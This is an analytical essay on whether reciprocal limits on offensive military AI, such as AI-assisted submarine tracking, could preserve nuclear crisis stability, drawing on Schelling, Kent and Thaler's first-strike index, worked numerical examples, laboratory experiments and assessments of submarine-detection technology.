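# Reciprocal limits on offensive military AI and crisis stability

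## What do crisis stability and reciprocal limits mean?

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in attacking first. Nuclear strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s. Some AI systems could weaken crisis stability by helping one nuclear state find and destroy another's weapons before the other can fire them. A state that fears such an attack has a reason to fire early. A reciprocal limit on these systems is a restriction that each rival accepts on the condition that the others observe it too.

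The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows how fear of a first strike can influence leaders. In the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the United States examined a plan for a first strike on the Soviet Union. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, learned of the plan early the next year, and *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) lists the alarm it caused among the likely reasons he sent missiles to Cuba. After the United States found the missiles, the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, wrote to Khrushchev on 26 October that an attack was probably 24 to 72 hours away (*Fidel Castro's Letter*). If the attack was an invasion, he wrote, Moscow must never let "the imperialists" launch the first nuclear strike (quoted on the blog dwkcommentaries, *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*). Khrushchev replied sharply that such a war would have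 killed millions in both East and West (Los Angeles Times, *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62*).

Khrushchev refused, but the war plans of both great powers followed Castro's reasoning. Acton writes that Soviet planning in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington meant to pre-empt as well. Early American plans also relied heavily on pre-emption. Each government had therefore prepared to strike first and had reason to suspect that the other had too.

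The American economist Thomas Schelling had described this trap four years before. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could turn a small chance of attack into a large one. His best-known illustration, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or may think that the householder thinks that he does, and every added layer supplies another reason to fire. Neither man has to want the fight. (In the first of Schelling's formal models the fear does not build up by degrees at all: it either tips both sides into attacking or changes nothing.)

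### Crisis stability, deterrence and arms races

Governments use the phrase "strategic stability" for almost anything, including good relations between states. In its narrow sense, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, still takes this definition as its baseline. Acton narrows the first part further, calling a crisis unstable only if a state has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first *out of fear that the other side is about to do so*. A state that turns to nuclear weapons because it is losing a conventional war needs a more even conventional balance, rather than the better-protected forces and better warning that reduce fear of a first strike. Acton's definition is the right one for judging limits on AI, since a ban on tools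 that hunt for nuclear weapons would do little for a government whose army is collapsing.

The words "or believes it has" matter too, because a system that does not work can still destabilise a crisis if the rival thinks it works.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. It addresses a state that wants to attack, whereas crisis stability concerns a state that has no wish to attack but expects to be attacked. A force can deter well and still be bad for crisis stability. Schelling compared the superpowers with gunfighters in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, so both have reason to be careful, but whoever draws first survives, which adds to any other reason to draw. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would need to hurry. In Schelling's terms, a balance of terror is stable only when neither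 side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back.

The two aims can conflict. Some American strategists have wanted the ability to disarm an opponent because it deters. During the Cold War, they argued that Moscow would be less likely to invade Western Europe if it believed the United States could survive a nuclear war relatively unscathed, and they accepted a somewhat greater danger of Soviet pre-emption in exchange. Acton does not settle that argument, but he cites it as a reason to keep the definitions separate, since combining them hides the trade-off. A limit on AI could improve crisis stability and still seem to one signatory to weaken deterrence.

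Arms-race stability concerns the same fear over a longer period. A government worried about a first strike can use its weapons within minutes or days, or raise their alert level within hours. Over months it can move existing missiles, as Khrushchev did, and over years it can build new ones. Acton treats all of these as responses to vulnerability. Analysts also use the term first-strike stability, which covers only technical factors such as the accuracy of missiles, the hardness of silos and the quality of interceptors. Cold War experts on both sides generally defined crisis stability in this technical sense, according to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. That definition is too narrow, because panic, bad advice and misread signals also push leaders towards striking, and limits on weapons do not directly address them.

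The fear of a first strike may have mattered less often than the strategists of the 1950s assumed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent essay on Schelling's legacy, argues that they built their theory on poor history. They treated Pearl Harbor as an attack that came without warning, although all sides understood that Washington's demands of Japan made war very likely. They treated the First World War as an accident of mobilisation timetables, although most historians now see deliberate political choices behind it. On this account, politics causes wars more than weapons do.

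The nuclear record does not refute the critics. Acton himself says that fear of an adversary's first strike has never led to nuclear use. The case most often cited as a near miss is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A secret American review from 1990, published by the National Security Archive (2015), concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It also found that some Soviet forces "were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack", as quoted by the National Security Archive. But a critic of the review, in a reply on the website Unredacted, objects that the reported Soviet alerts have no firm dates placing them within the exercise, and that the reviewers had not properly researched one of their claims about NATO's actions.

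Acton defends crisis stability as a conditional claim. If relations have already broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that neither government feels pressed to fire first. Nobody sensible, he says, ever claimed that weapons cause wars by themselves. His defence seems right, and the history of alerts and pre-emptive war plans is reason enough to take the pressure seriously. It also justifies only modest expectations, because a limit on AI could remove at most one of several ways a nuclear war could start.

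Rivals may not share the concept. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed in 2013 treats balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability, and some of the writers doubt that the classic theory fits a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. Soviet leaders never embraced mutual vulnerability as a goal, which made joint measures harder to negotiate. Acton thinks it also made stability more important, because a government that plans to fight a nuclear war and limit the damage especially needs to believe that its opponent has nothing to gain by striking first.

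### Which capabilities count as offensive

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could retaliate. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* recounts that by 1969, when the superpowers began to negotiate limits, stability usually meant that each could absorb a large nuclear attack and still deliver an overwhelmingly destructive reply. The number of weapons that would survive matters more than the total. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. Missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and hide at sea, became the standard example of a force that could wait out an attack before retaliating.

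A counterforce strike is an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system, meant to prevent or reduce retaliation. This command system, known as nuclear command and control, includes the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. It deserves as much attention as the weapons because cutting the link between a leader and a missile disables the missile, at least for a while, even if the missile itself is undamaged.

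A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack can plan to launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence before the attack lands. Its missiles then no longer need to survive, but its leaders have only minutes to decide and must rely on machines that can be wrong. Acton writes that the Soviet Union developed this option from the early 1970s. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles that did not exist. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay on whether AI will make nuclear war more likely, notes that nuclear war could easily have followed if he had trusted the system. Schelling had already recognized that striking on warning starts a war if the alarm is false and gives up the last chance to deter one if the alarm is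 true.

These definitions use "offensive" in an unusual sense, to mean a capability that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. Schelling called a weapon "profoundly defensive" if it can kill only people and cannot damage the other side's striking force, because its owner gains nothing by using it first. The owner of a weapon that seeks out missiles and bombers does have an incentive to use it first.

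A missile interceptor therefore counts, although its job is to stop incoming warheads. It may be unable to stop a full attack but still good enough against the few missiles left after a counterforce strike. Acton reports that potential adversaries of the United States fear this combination of precise conventional weapons and missile defences. A cyber tool that blinds early-warning sensors or scrambles launch orders also counts. RAND, the American research organisation, lists vulnerable warning satellites and sophisticated cyber attack among the pressures towards escalation between the United States and Russia. Sensors count when they show an attacker where to aim. Many lethal weapons fall outside the category. An AI-guided drone that hunts tanks doesn't count, because it does not threaten a submarine at sea or a missile in its silo, but the same drone would count if it were used against mobile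 missile launchers.

Sorting weapons by effect is correct in principle but difficult in practice because, as Schelling admitted, most weapons lie somewhere between purely first-strike and purely retaliatory. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprinted 1960 essay, uses the reconnaissance satellite as an example. A satellite may warn a defender of an attack, which steadies both sides, or it may supply an attacker with targets, and analysts may change their minds within a year about which it does. AI that interprets sensor data will raise the same difficulty, and probably make it worse, because software changes faster than satellites do.

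### Reciprocal limits and confidence-building measures

A reciprocal limit depends on each side expecting the other to abstain only if it does the same. The two sides don't need to trust each other, and Schelling thought that pretending to could get in the way. The limit doesn't have to be written either. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without a treaty, each presumably aware that if it resumed, the other would too. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Tacit limits have to be simple. Both sides can recognise "no tests" without discussing it, whereas a rule permitting some yields at some altitudes would soon lead to disputes. A written limit can draw finer distinctions, and the two sides' obligations need not be numerically equal.

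Such limits take five forms.

- Caps on numbers fix how many of a given system each side may hold.
- Bans on targets or uses leave a capability in place and forbid certain things with it, such as jamming the other side's military communications, which Schelling listed among the restraints that both superpowers already observed.
- Limits on areas keep forces out of agreed zones; he suggested that moving missile sites further apart could make each side's missiles less accurate against the other's.
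- Limits on inputs restrict what a state needs in order to build or improve a capability, which for AI could mean compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems.
- Duties to notify oblige each side to announce specified activities, for instance a missile launch or a large exercise, before they begin.

None of these is the same as disarmament, and a lower cap can be worse than a higher one. Schelling supposed that an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's, and that a hundred surviving missiles are enough to deter. An attacker then needs just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 below that level, but more than 2,400 to do the same to a force of 800. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that, for the American and Soviet arsenals of the time, the type and posture of the forces mattered more than the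 total, and that cuts alone might have increased instability.

Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as hotlines and advance notice, that reduce misunderstanding without capping forces. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes another, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Advance notice is a confidence-building measure when it is a courtesy that either government may drop, but it becomes a reciprocal limit when both are bound to give it, because neither may then act unannounced and a breach by one frees the other from its obligation.

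The two kinds of step address different fears. A government can use a hotline to convince its rival that the attack the rival thinks it sees is not happening. But a hotline doesn't help if the rival correctly believes that it could be disarmed next week. Reducing that fear requires limiting what the other side can do or making the threatened forces better able to survive an attack.

Anyone arguing for reciprocal limits on offensive military AI therefore has to show that the limits would give both sides less reason to strike first, that each side could tell whether the other was keeping them, and that the states concerned, including any that believes itself ahead, would accept them.

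## When does a mutual limit reduce the incentive to strike first?

A mutual limit reduces the incentive to strike first when it brings the cost of striking first closer to the cost of being struck. Set the cost of peace at 0. Let C1 be what a state expects to suffer if it strikes first, and C2 what it expects to suffer if its rival does. A government that strikes pays C1. A government that waits pays C2 if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so if p is its estimate of the chance of attack, waiting costs p × C2 on average. Striking looks cheaper when

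C1 < p × C2, or equivalently p > C1/C2.

The first-strike ratio, C1/C2, is how sure a government would have to be of an attack before striking first made sense. At a ratio of 0.9 it would have to be 90 per cent sure, and at 0.2 only 20 per cent. This holds even if C1 is a catastrophe, as long as C2 is a worse one.

This framing owes much to Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Kent recalls a "nagging concern" about how American planners usually tested deterrence. They compared the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with the zero damage it would suffer if it did nothing. Kent thought that in a crisis, Soviet leaders might instead compare striking first with waiting and then absorbing an American strike, and that American leaders would be making the same comparison about a Soviet strike.

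The threshold falls if peace also has a cost. In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Canavan (2001) assumed that a hostile state bears some cost x whenever it leaves its rival unharmed. The threshold then becomes (C1 − x)/(C2 − x). Once C1 falls to x, the threshold reaches zero, and the state would strike even if it felt perfectly safe. Fear plays no part in that decision, so it falls outside Acton's definition of crisis stability, and the rest of this section keeps the cost of peace at 0.

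### The Kent–Thaler index

The 1988 study by Kent, Randall DeValk and David Thaler plotted how many weapons each superpower would have left after a first strike, and shaded the regions of the graph that looked dangerous. Kent and Thaler turned this into a single number the following year. They first needed a definition of cost, and the RAND memoir gives it as follows for a state A at war with a state B:

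C = D_A + λ(1 − D_B)

D_A is the share of A's "value", such as population, war industry and national leadership, that the war destroys. D_B is the same share for B, so 1 − D_B is the share of B's value that A failed to destroy. λ (lambda) is the weight A gives to that failure compared with its own losses. Kent set λ at 0.3 because he thought each side would care more about limiting its own damage than about hurting the other. If both lose 70 per cent of their value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

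The formula gives each side a cost for going first and a cost for going second. The index multiplies the two ratios:

Index = (C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union)

Kent's index runs from 0, where at least one side could avoid all losses by striking first, to 1, where neither side could reduce its losses by doing so. Kent used the index mainly to compare one pair of forces with another, and did not treat any particular value as a measure of how safe the world was.

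The two ratios are more useful than their product for judging a limit on AI. An index of 0.13 could come from two governments that each have a ratio of 0.36, or from one with a ratio of 0.15 facing another with a ratio of 0.87. In the second case, one government has a strong reason to strike early and the other has almost none, so a limit that treated them alike would not address the problem.

### A worked example

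The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real arsenal. Let the damage to a country from n warheads landing on it be 1 − e^(−n/1000), where e is about 2.718. Each additional warhead therefore adds less damage than the one before. The formula comes from Canavan's *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (1997), where 1,000 is the number of targets that the country values. Canavan calls the form plausible but not unique.

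Suppose that two equal rivals could each land 1,000 warheads in a first strike, and that the side struck first loses 0.63. Without a limit, AI tracking shows the attacker where most of the victim's submarines and mobile launchers are, and only 100 warheads survive to land in reply. The attacker then loses 0.095, and the ratio of this to the loss from being struck first is about 0.15. If both sides accept a cap on tracking, 800 warheads survive, the attacker loses 0.55, and the ratio is about 0.87. The probability of being attacked at which a government would strike first therefore rises from about 15 per cent to about 87 per cent. The index rises from 0.02 to 0.76, although neither side has given up any warheads.

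Adding Kent's term for damage not inflicted, with λ at 0.3, changes the two ratios only to 0.23 and 0.86. The figure of 1,000 in the exponent matters far more. Some leaders might regard 100 warheads on their country as ruinous. If 100 replaces 1,000 in the formula, the ratio is 0.63 without the cap and almost exactly 1 with it. The cap still helps, but much of the restraint exists without it. Tracking therefore does the most harm, and a cap on tracking does the most good, where a government believes that it could survive a reduced retaliation in reasonable shape. Countries also differ in how easily a rival can hurt them, so equal numbers of surviving warheads may not restrain two attackers equally. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, because American value was more concentrated.

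Canavan calculated how the ratio changes with the probability that one attacking warhead destroys the missile it is aimed at. He gave each side 1,000 missiles with three warheads apiece. The ratio was about 0.25 when destruction was almost certain and rose to 1 when the probability fell to 0.4. Better knowledge of a mobile launcher's location raises this probability, much as a more accurate warhead does, and limiting that knowledge lowers it.

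### How each side's fear feeds the other's

So far p has been a fixed number, but a government's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the other government fears. Suppose each side sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and a 10 per cent chance that a false report has persuaded the other that an attack is 50 per cent likely. If the ratio is 0.15, a rival that has received such a report will strike. The total chance of attack is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, which is above the threshold, so even a government that has received no false report has reason to strike. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each then has good grounds to expect an attack. If the ratio is 0.87, the misled rival waits, and the chance of attack stays at 10 per cent, which is too low to give the other government reason to strike.

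A high ratio therefore helps in two ways, because a government tolerates more suspicion before it acts and also has less reason to be suspicious. The second benefit is lost if only one side's ratio rises.

Canavan's 2001 paper shows that even a very small incentive to strike first can lead to an attack. It models two equal rivals, each with 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones, and adds warheads to the vulnerable missiles. Once each of these carried about 3.5 warheads, striking first became very slightly better than peace for a moderately aggressive state. A rival that saw this coming and had the chance to act would strike at once, because going second would mean an enormous loss. Canavan adds that neither government can know precisely how much the other would lose, so either might strike on a misjudgement.

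In the same model, uncertainty about who would fire first discourages both sides from entering the confrontation, because each has to average the costs of going first and going second, weighted by the chance of each. At five warheads per vulnerable missile, going first cost 0.33, going second cost 0.74 and peace cost 0.38. Neither side then had a reason to enter the confrontation as long as its chance of firing first was between 12 and 88 per cent. Anything that made one government confident of being first, such as much faster warning and planning, would remove this restraint even if the missiles stayed the same.

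Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, studied a bargaining game in which two states may challenge each other over disputed territory. Aggression by one state made the other more aggressive when the losses from conflict were fairly small and the first mover had a large advantage. When the losses were very large, the game resembled Chicken, in which each side backs down if it expects the other to hold firm, and wars came from failed deterrence rather than mistrust. They also found that raising the losses from a low level made challenges more likely, because each side would concede more to avoid a fight, which gave the other more to gain from a challenge. Further increases discouraged challenges only when the losses were already high.

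Their game is about land, and no player has to decide whether to fire before missiles arrive. The result is still a reason not to expect too much from a mutual limit. A limit that secures both retaliatory forces may remove the fear of a disarming strike but leave the rivals free to press each other harder over an island or a border.

### What the limit has to cover

The effect of a mutual limit depends heavily on whether it restricts submarines or the means of hunting them. Suppose that an attacker can destroy each of a rival's missile submarines with probability 0.9, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^N, where N is the number of boats: 41 per cent for 5 boats, 65 per cent for 10 and 88 per cent for 20. A treaty that cut both fleets from 20 boats to 5 would reduce armaments, but it would also more than halve each side's chance of keeping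 at least one boat with which to retaliate. A limit on hunting that lowered the probability of destroying each boat from 0.9 to 0.5 would give a fleet of 5 a 97 per cent chance of having a survivor, which is higher than the chance for a fleet of 20 without the limit.

All of this assumes that each submarine's loss is independent of the others, which is optimistic. Submarines of one class share a hull design, a noise signature and often a home port, so a tracking method that works on one may work on all. Software makes this more likely, since an attacker can copy the same trained model to every sensor. (The next section covers how close anyone is to tracking submarines this way.) Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has a method that finds every boat, and that without it each boat is destroyed independently with probability 0.8. The risk to any one boat is still 0.9, but extra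 boats now add very little protection.

| Number of boats | Independent, 0.9 chance of loss each | Even chance that one method finds them all | Independent, hunting capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | over 99.9% |

*Chance that at least one submarine survives (illustrative).*

However many boats the defender builds, the third column never rises above 50 per cent.

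A weakness shared by all the boats also lowers the first-strike ratio. If each of 20 boats carries 50 warheads and 100 warheads survive on average, as in the uncapped case above, the ratio is about 0.15 when the boats' fates are independent. It falls to 0.10 when there is a 90 per cent chance that all the boats are lost and a 10 per cent chance that all survive. The average number of survivors is the same, but a rare reply by the whole fleet hurts the attacker less, on average, than a frequent reply by one or two boats. An attacker might still hesitate at a one-in-ten chance of facing the entire fleet, but only while it doubted its method. If it could follow every boat for weeks beforehand, it would know whether the method worked and could choose when to strike.

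Kent found that cuts alone might increase instability for the same reason. To avoid this under START, the American–Soviet strategic arms treaty then being negotiated, each side would have had to keep a larger share of its forces ready and dispersed from day to day. Cutting the number of missile submarines without raising the percentage at sea would remove an important part of each side's ability to retaliate, and a ban on mobile land missiles would also weaken that ability. Kent and colleagues therefore advised combining any reduction with safer basing. American analysts later argued over how low a submarine ceiling could safely go.

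Kent also thought that sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert early in a crisis would make it more stable, because an attacker would have less to hit. The common view is that such steps bring war closer. Kent's argument holds only if the other government can tell dispersal from preparation to attack, an assumption built into the calculation. Still, a limit that forbade dispersal to keep a crisis calm could leave forces exposed when an attack is most likely.

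Around 1985, a US interagency group complained that Kent's approach to arms control "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviets to make their forces less vulnerable. The group withdrew the remark only after vigorous protest. By the logic of the ratio, less vulnerable Soviet forces were an advantage because they reduced the incentive to strike first.

### One-sided limits and cheating

In the example, if only one of the two rivals accepts a cap on tracking, the uncapped state can still disarm the other, so its ratio stays at 0.15. The capped state has a ratio of 0.87 and little to gain by striking first, but it knows that its rival would need only a small scare to do so. It may therefore keep its missiles ready to launch on warning, which gives the rival a new reason for fear.

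Klaus Abbink, Lu Dong and Lingbo Huang staged a simple version of this situation in a laboratory for *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019). They put 228 students at Monash University in Australia into pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend one dollar on a "token", which represented a rocket. In any round, a player could also pay 1.50 dollars to "deactivate" the other. If the player with more tokens did this, the other player lost all past lottery earnings and 90 per cent of future ones, and could never strike back. A player who struck with fewer tokens deactivated only themselves. If both players had the same number of tokens, a strike deactivated both.

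Nobody could profit from a strike. A player interested only in money, and sure that the other was too, would buy no rockets and attack no one. Many of the students did both. The researchers ran four versions of the game:

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Both start equal and rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
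| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Players could buy only whole rockets, so when one started half a rocket ahead, the two could never be level. Nine of the players who started ahead struck in the first round. When players started equal, one still came to hold more rockets in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually at once.

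These results fit the threshold well. For a player who was ahead, striking cost 1.50 dollars, while being struck cost almost everything, so the first-strike ratio was below one tenth. At that ratio, even a slight suspicion of attack is enough to justify striking first. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the claim that a one-sided advantage is dangerous even when nobody wants to use it for gain. The groups were small, and the difference between the equal and unequal starts only just reached the conventional level of statistical significance. Students risking about 30 dollars may also decide differently from a cabinet. The players had no means of agreeing to a limit, and the rules guaranteed that players with equal numbers were safe, whereas two equal nuclear forces may both be vulnerable.

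An unequal balance did not always lead to a strike. Nine pairs in the half-rocket version stayed at peace, and in seven of them one player kept a lead of at least one and a half rockets. A lead that large gave the leader time to react if the other player began to catch up. Abbink and colleagues found that most strikes came when only half a rocket separated the players. A narrow lead that the other side might soon close looks like the worst position, and a limit that left one state slightly better at hunting submarines could produce such a lead.

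A limit between two nuclear states is one-sided if a third has not signed it. In Canavan's three-sided model, a strong state could mount a large first strike on a weak one with a small part of its forces. The strong state had an incentive to strike when it could and the weak state to pre-empt when it had to, and both incentives grew as forces shrank. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extended the analysis to every possible coalition of the major nuclear powers. A cap that makes two rivals less likely to strike each other can therefore leave a smaller third power with as much reason to fear an attack as before.

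Undetected cheating also makes a limit one-sided. If one state secretly builds the banned tracking system, its ratio drops to 0.15 while its rival still believes that both ratios are 0.87. The rival stays calm, which gives the cheater less to fear, so undetected cheating creates an opportunity more than a spiral. A spiral begins when the rival suspects that the other state could disarm it. That suspicion raises p on both sides, and raises it just as far if it is false.

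The students were more peaceful when rockets were hidden, because a player who could not see the other's stock could not know whether a strike would succeed. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player held more rockets at some point, and none of those pairs ended in a strike. All three strikes in this version ruined both players, and one was a mistake. Similarly, retaliatory forces protect their owner best when the enemy knows that they exist but not where they are. Kent had reached the same conclusion but chose not to publicize it. He thought some cheating on arms control agreements could *improve* first-strike stability if each side knew that the other had extra weapons but could not find them. A secret tracking system has the opposite effect, because the attacker no longer doubts that a strike would succeed, while the victim still believes its forces are safe. Verification of a limit on AI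 would therefore need to reveal systems that track submarines without revealing where the submarines are.

### Competition moves to uncapped means

Both sides might comply fully with the cap on tracking and still lose its benefit. In the example, the cap lets 800 warheads survive. If a cyber attack on nuclear command and control stopped launch orders from reaching 700 of them, only 100 would land, and the ratio would return to 0.15.

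Missile defence has a less obvious effect, because it protects its owner whether the owner strikes first or second. Suppose one state can intercept 700 warheads. If it strikes first, 100 of the 800 warheads fired in reply get through, and if it is struck first, 300 of the 1,000 do. Its ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.37. With 900 interceptions, it suffers no damage if it strikes first but some if it waits, so its ratio is zero. Above 1,000, it is safe either way and has no reason to strike first. Kent and DeValk called the middle position "conditional survival", meaning that a country survives only if it strikes first.

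Their calculations for the 1980s showed that equal defences could have very unequal effects. They assumed that each superpower could intercept 3,800 warheads. If the United States struck first, 3,200 Soviet missile warheads would still get through in retaliation. If the Soviet Union struck first, the United States would have exactly 3,800 missile warheads left, and Soviet defences could stop them all. The outcomes differed because the Soviet Union had many more warheads suited to destroying silos. To deny the Soviet Union conditional survival, the United States would have had to build defences at nearly twice the Soviet rate. Identical ceilings on an AI capability could also have unequal effects if one side's forces were easier to find.

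Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, added defences to their index and found that the incentive to strike first was strongest when both sides had moderate deployments, a region they called a sinkhole. Kent once showed the graph to a senior official of the missile defence programme, who pointed near the bottom of the sinkhole and said, "This is where we want to be." The paper concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode first-strike stability. Kent and Thaler allowed that a low level of defence might stop accidental launches or an attack by a small third country without doing this harm, but judged that the first phase of the American plan exceeded that level.

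A limit on AI need not cover every route to a disarming strike, but it has to cover enough of them that states can't simply shift their effort to another. A cap on tracking alone keeps most of its value if interceptors are few and command links are sturdy. Otherwise, the weapons that survive because of the cap may not receive launch orders or may be intercepted.

### Leaders who do not calculate

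The threshold applies to a leader who compares two losses and a probability. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, another RAND report, Paul Davis (1989) doubts that a leader on the edge of nuclear war would do so. He wrote short scenarios that ended plausibly in a first strike, compared the reasoning in them with what psychologists know about human error, and arranged the results as a tree of paths to the decision. Most of the paths involved "desperation and fatalism rather than calculation". In these, a leader concludes that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy is almost certain to strike, or that going first is the only chance of survival, however small. People under stress ignore unlikely outcomes, exaggerate the merits of the option they already favour and resist news that contradicts them. Davis thought that analysts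 usually overemphasized force posture relative to these habits of mind.

The objection weakens the model most when leaders are nearly certain of attack. A leader who is 95 per cent certain will strike whether the ratio is 0.15 or 0.87, and fatalism consists largely of such unjustified certainty. Only a ratio of 1 would make the estimate of p irrelevant, and no limit on AI could guarantee that. Leaders under pressure also don't weigh averages. Davis expected them to reject some options by focusing on the worst case and to seize on others by focusing on the best.

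His evidence is also limited, because the scenarios were invented and, as he says, models of this kind cannot be tested against experience. He found some comfort in political leaders, who are seldom overawed by technical military calculations and place enormous value on keeping their own country from destruction. He worried more about military commanders who might have been delegated authority and might see their task as completing a mission.

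The argument still holds as a claim about which situations are worse than others. Kent deliberately left panic and bad information out of his index because he did not believe anyone could quantify them. He wanted only to make sure that the forces themselves would not be a prominent cause of disaster. Davis accepts that much and notes that highly unstable forces can make the "dangerous ideas" correct. If a tracking system really can find every submarine, an adviser who says that waiting means ruin is right, and staying calm does not change that. If a limit has kept anyone from building such a system, the same advice is false and others can say so. The limit also removes the best outcome a desperate leader could hope for from a first strike, which is no retaliation.

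Davis wanted governments to address leaders' decision-making as well as weapons. He recommended war games and background briefings for senior leaders, and staff procedures to catch known reasoning errors before a president acted on them. He also wanted planners to say plainly and often that even a first strike could not save the country from devastation. That was true for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1989. Whether it stays true depends on what AI can do to submarines, mobile missiles and command systems.

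## Which AI capabilities could make a first strike look worthwhile?

A disarming strike requires an attacker to complete several hard tasks within minutes of one another. It must find the enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop or delay its launch orders, and shoot down most of the missiles it still manages to launch. Progress on any of these tasks reduces the damage the attacker expects to suffer if it strikes first, which lowers the first-strike ratio.

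Analysts disagree about whether money or physics is the main obstacle. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that all the tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive at the necessary scale. He thinks AI could change that by the mid-2030s. Eli Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has studied the hunt for submarines in detail and found that most proposed methods face technical limits that nobody has a plausible way around.

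### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, either listening for machinery and propellers (passive sonar) or sending out a pulse and listening for its echo (active sonar). In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and commercial shipping keeps adding noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to find all of an enemy's submarines at the same moment, across tens of millions of square miles, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

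*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026, *International Security*) examined the technologies that analysts most often cite as threats to missile submarines: quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors, advanced acoustic sensors and LiDAR, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Only one use of them, AI that processes passive sonar signals, improved the odds of detection. Sanchez's MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explained why the others fail. Quantum sensors and better acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection today. (A more sensitive instrument is little help when the sea's own noise drowns out the signal.) Space-based sensors and LiDAR would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future.

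AI helps with sonar because it can pick out faint patterns that a human operator would miss. Sanchez calls the gains in the open literature evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and he considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Better software cannot remove the trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms, one of the limits that *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) discusses. In an invented example, ten submarines hide in 20 million square kilometres of ocean, divided into 200,000 squares that are each 10 kilometres across. A detector that finds nine in ten submarines and wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand would report nine real contacts and about 200 false ones. If AI cut the false alarms to a tenth, the navy would have about 29 places to search instead of 209, which would help greatly in a long war, but it would still miss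 the tenth submarine.

The submarine's owner can make each stage harder. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, false sensor data, and decoys that play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick adds that the new sensors and underwater drones can also protect submarines, and that a navy can install and maintain them much more easily near its own coast than in a distant ocean. He expects protection to improve faster than the threat, and missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least another 20 years.

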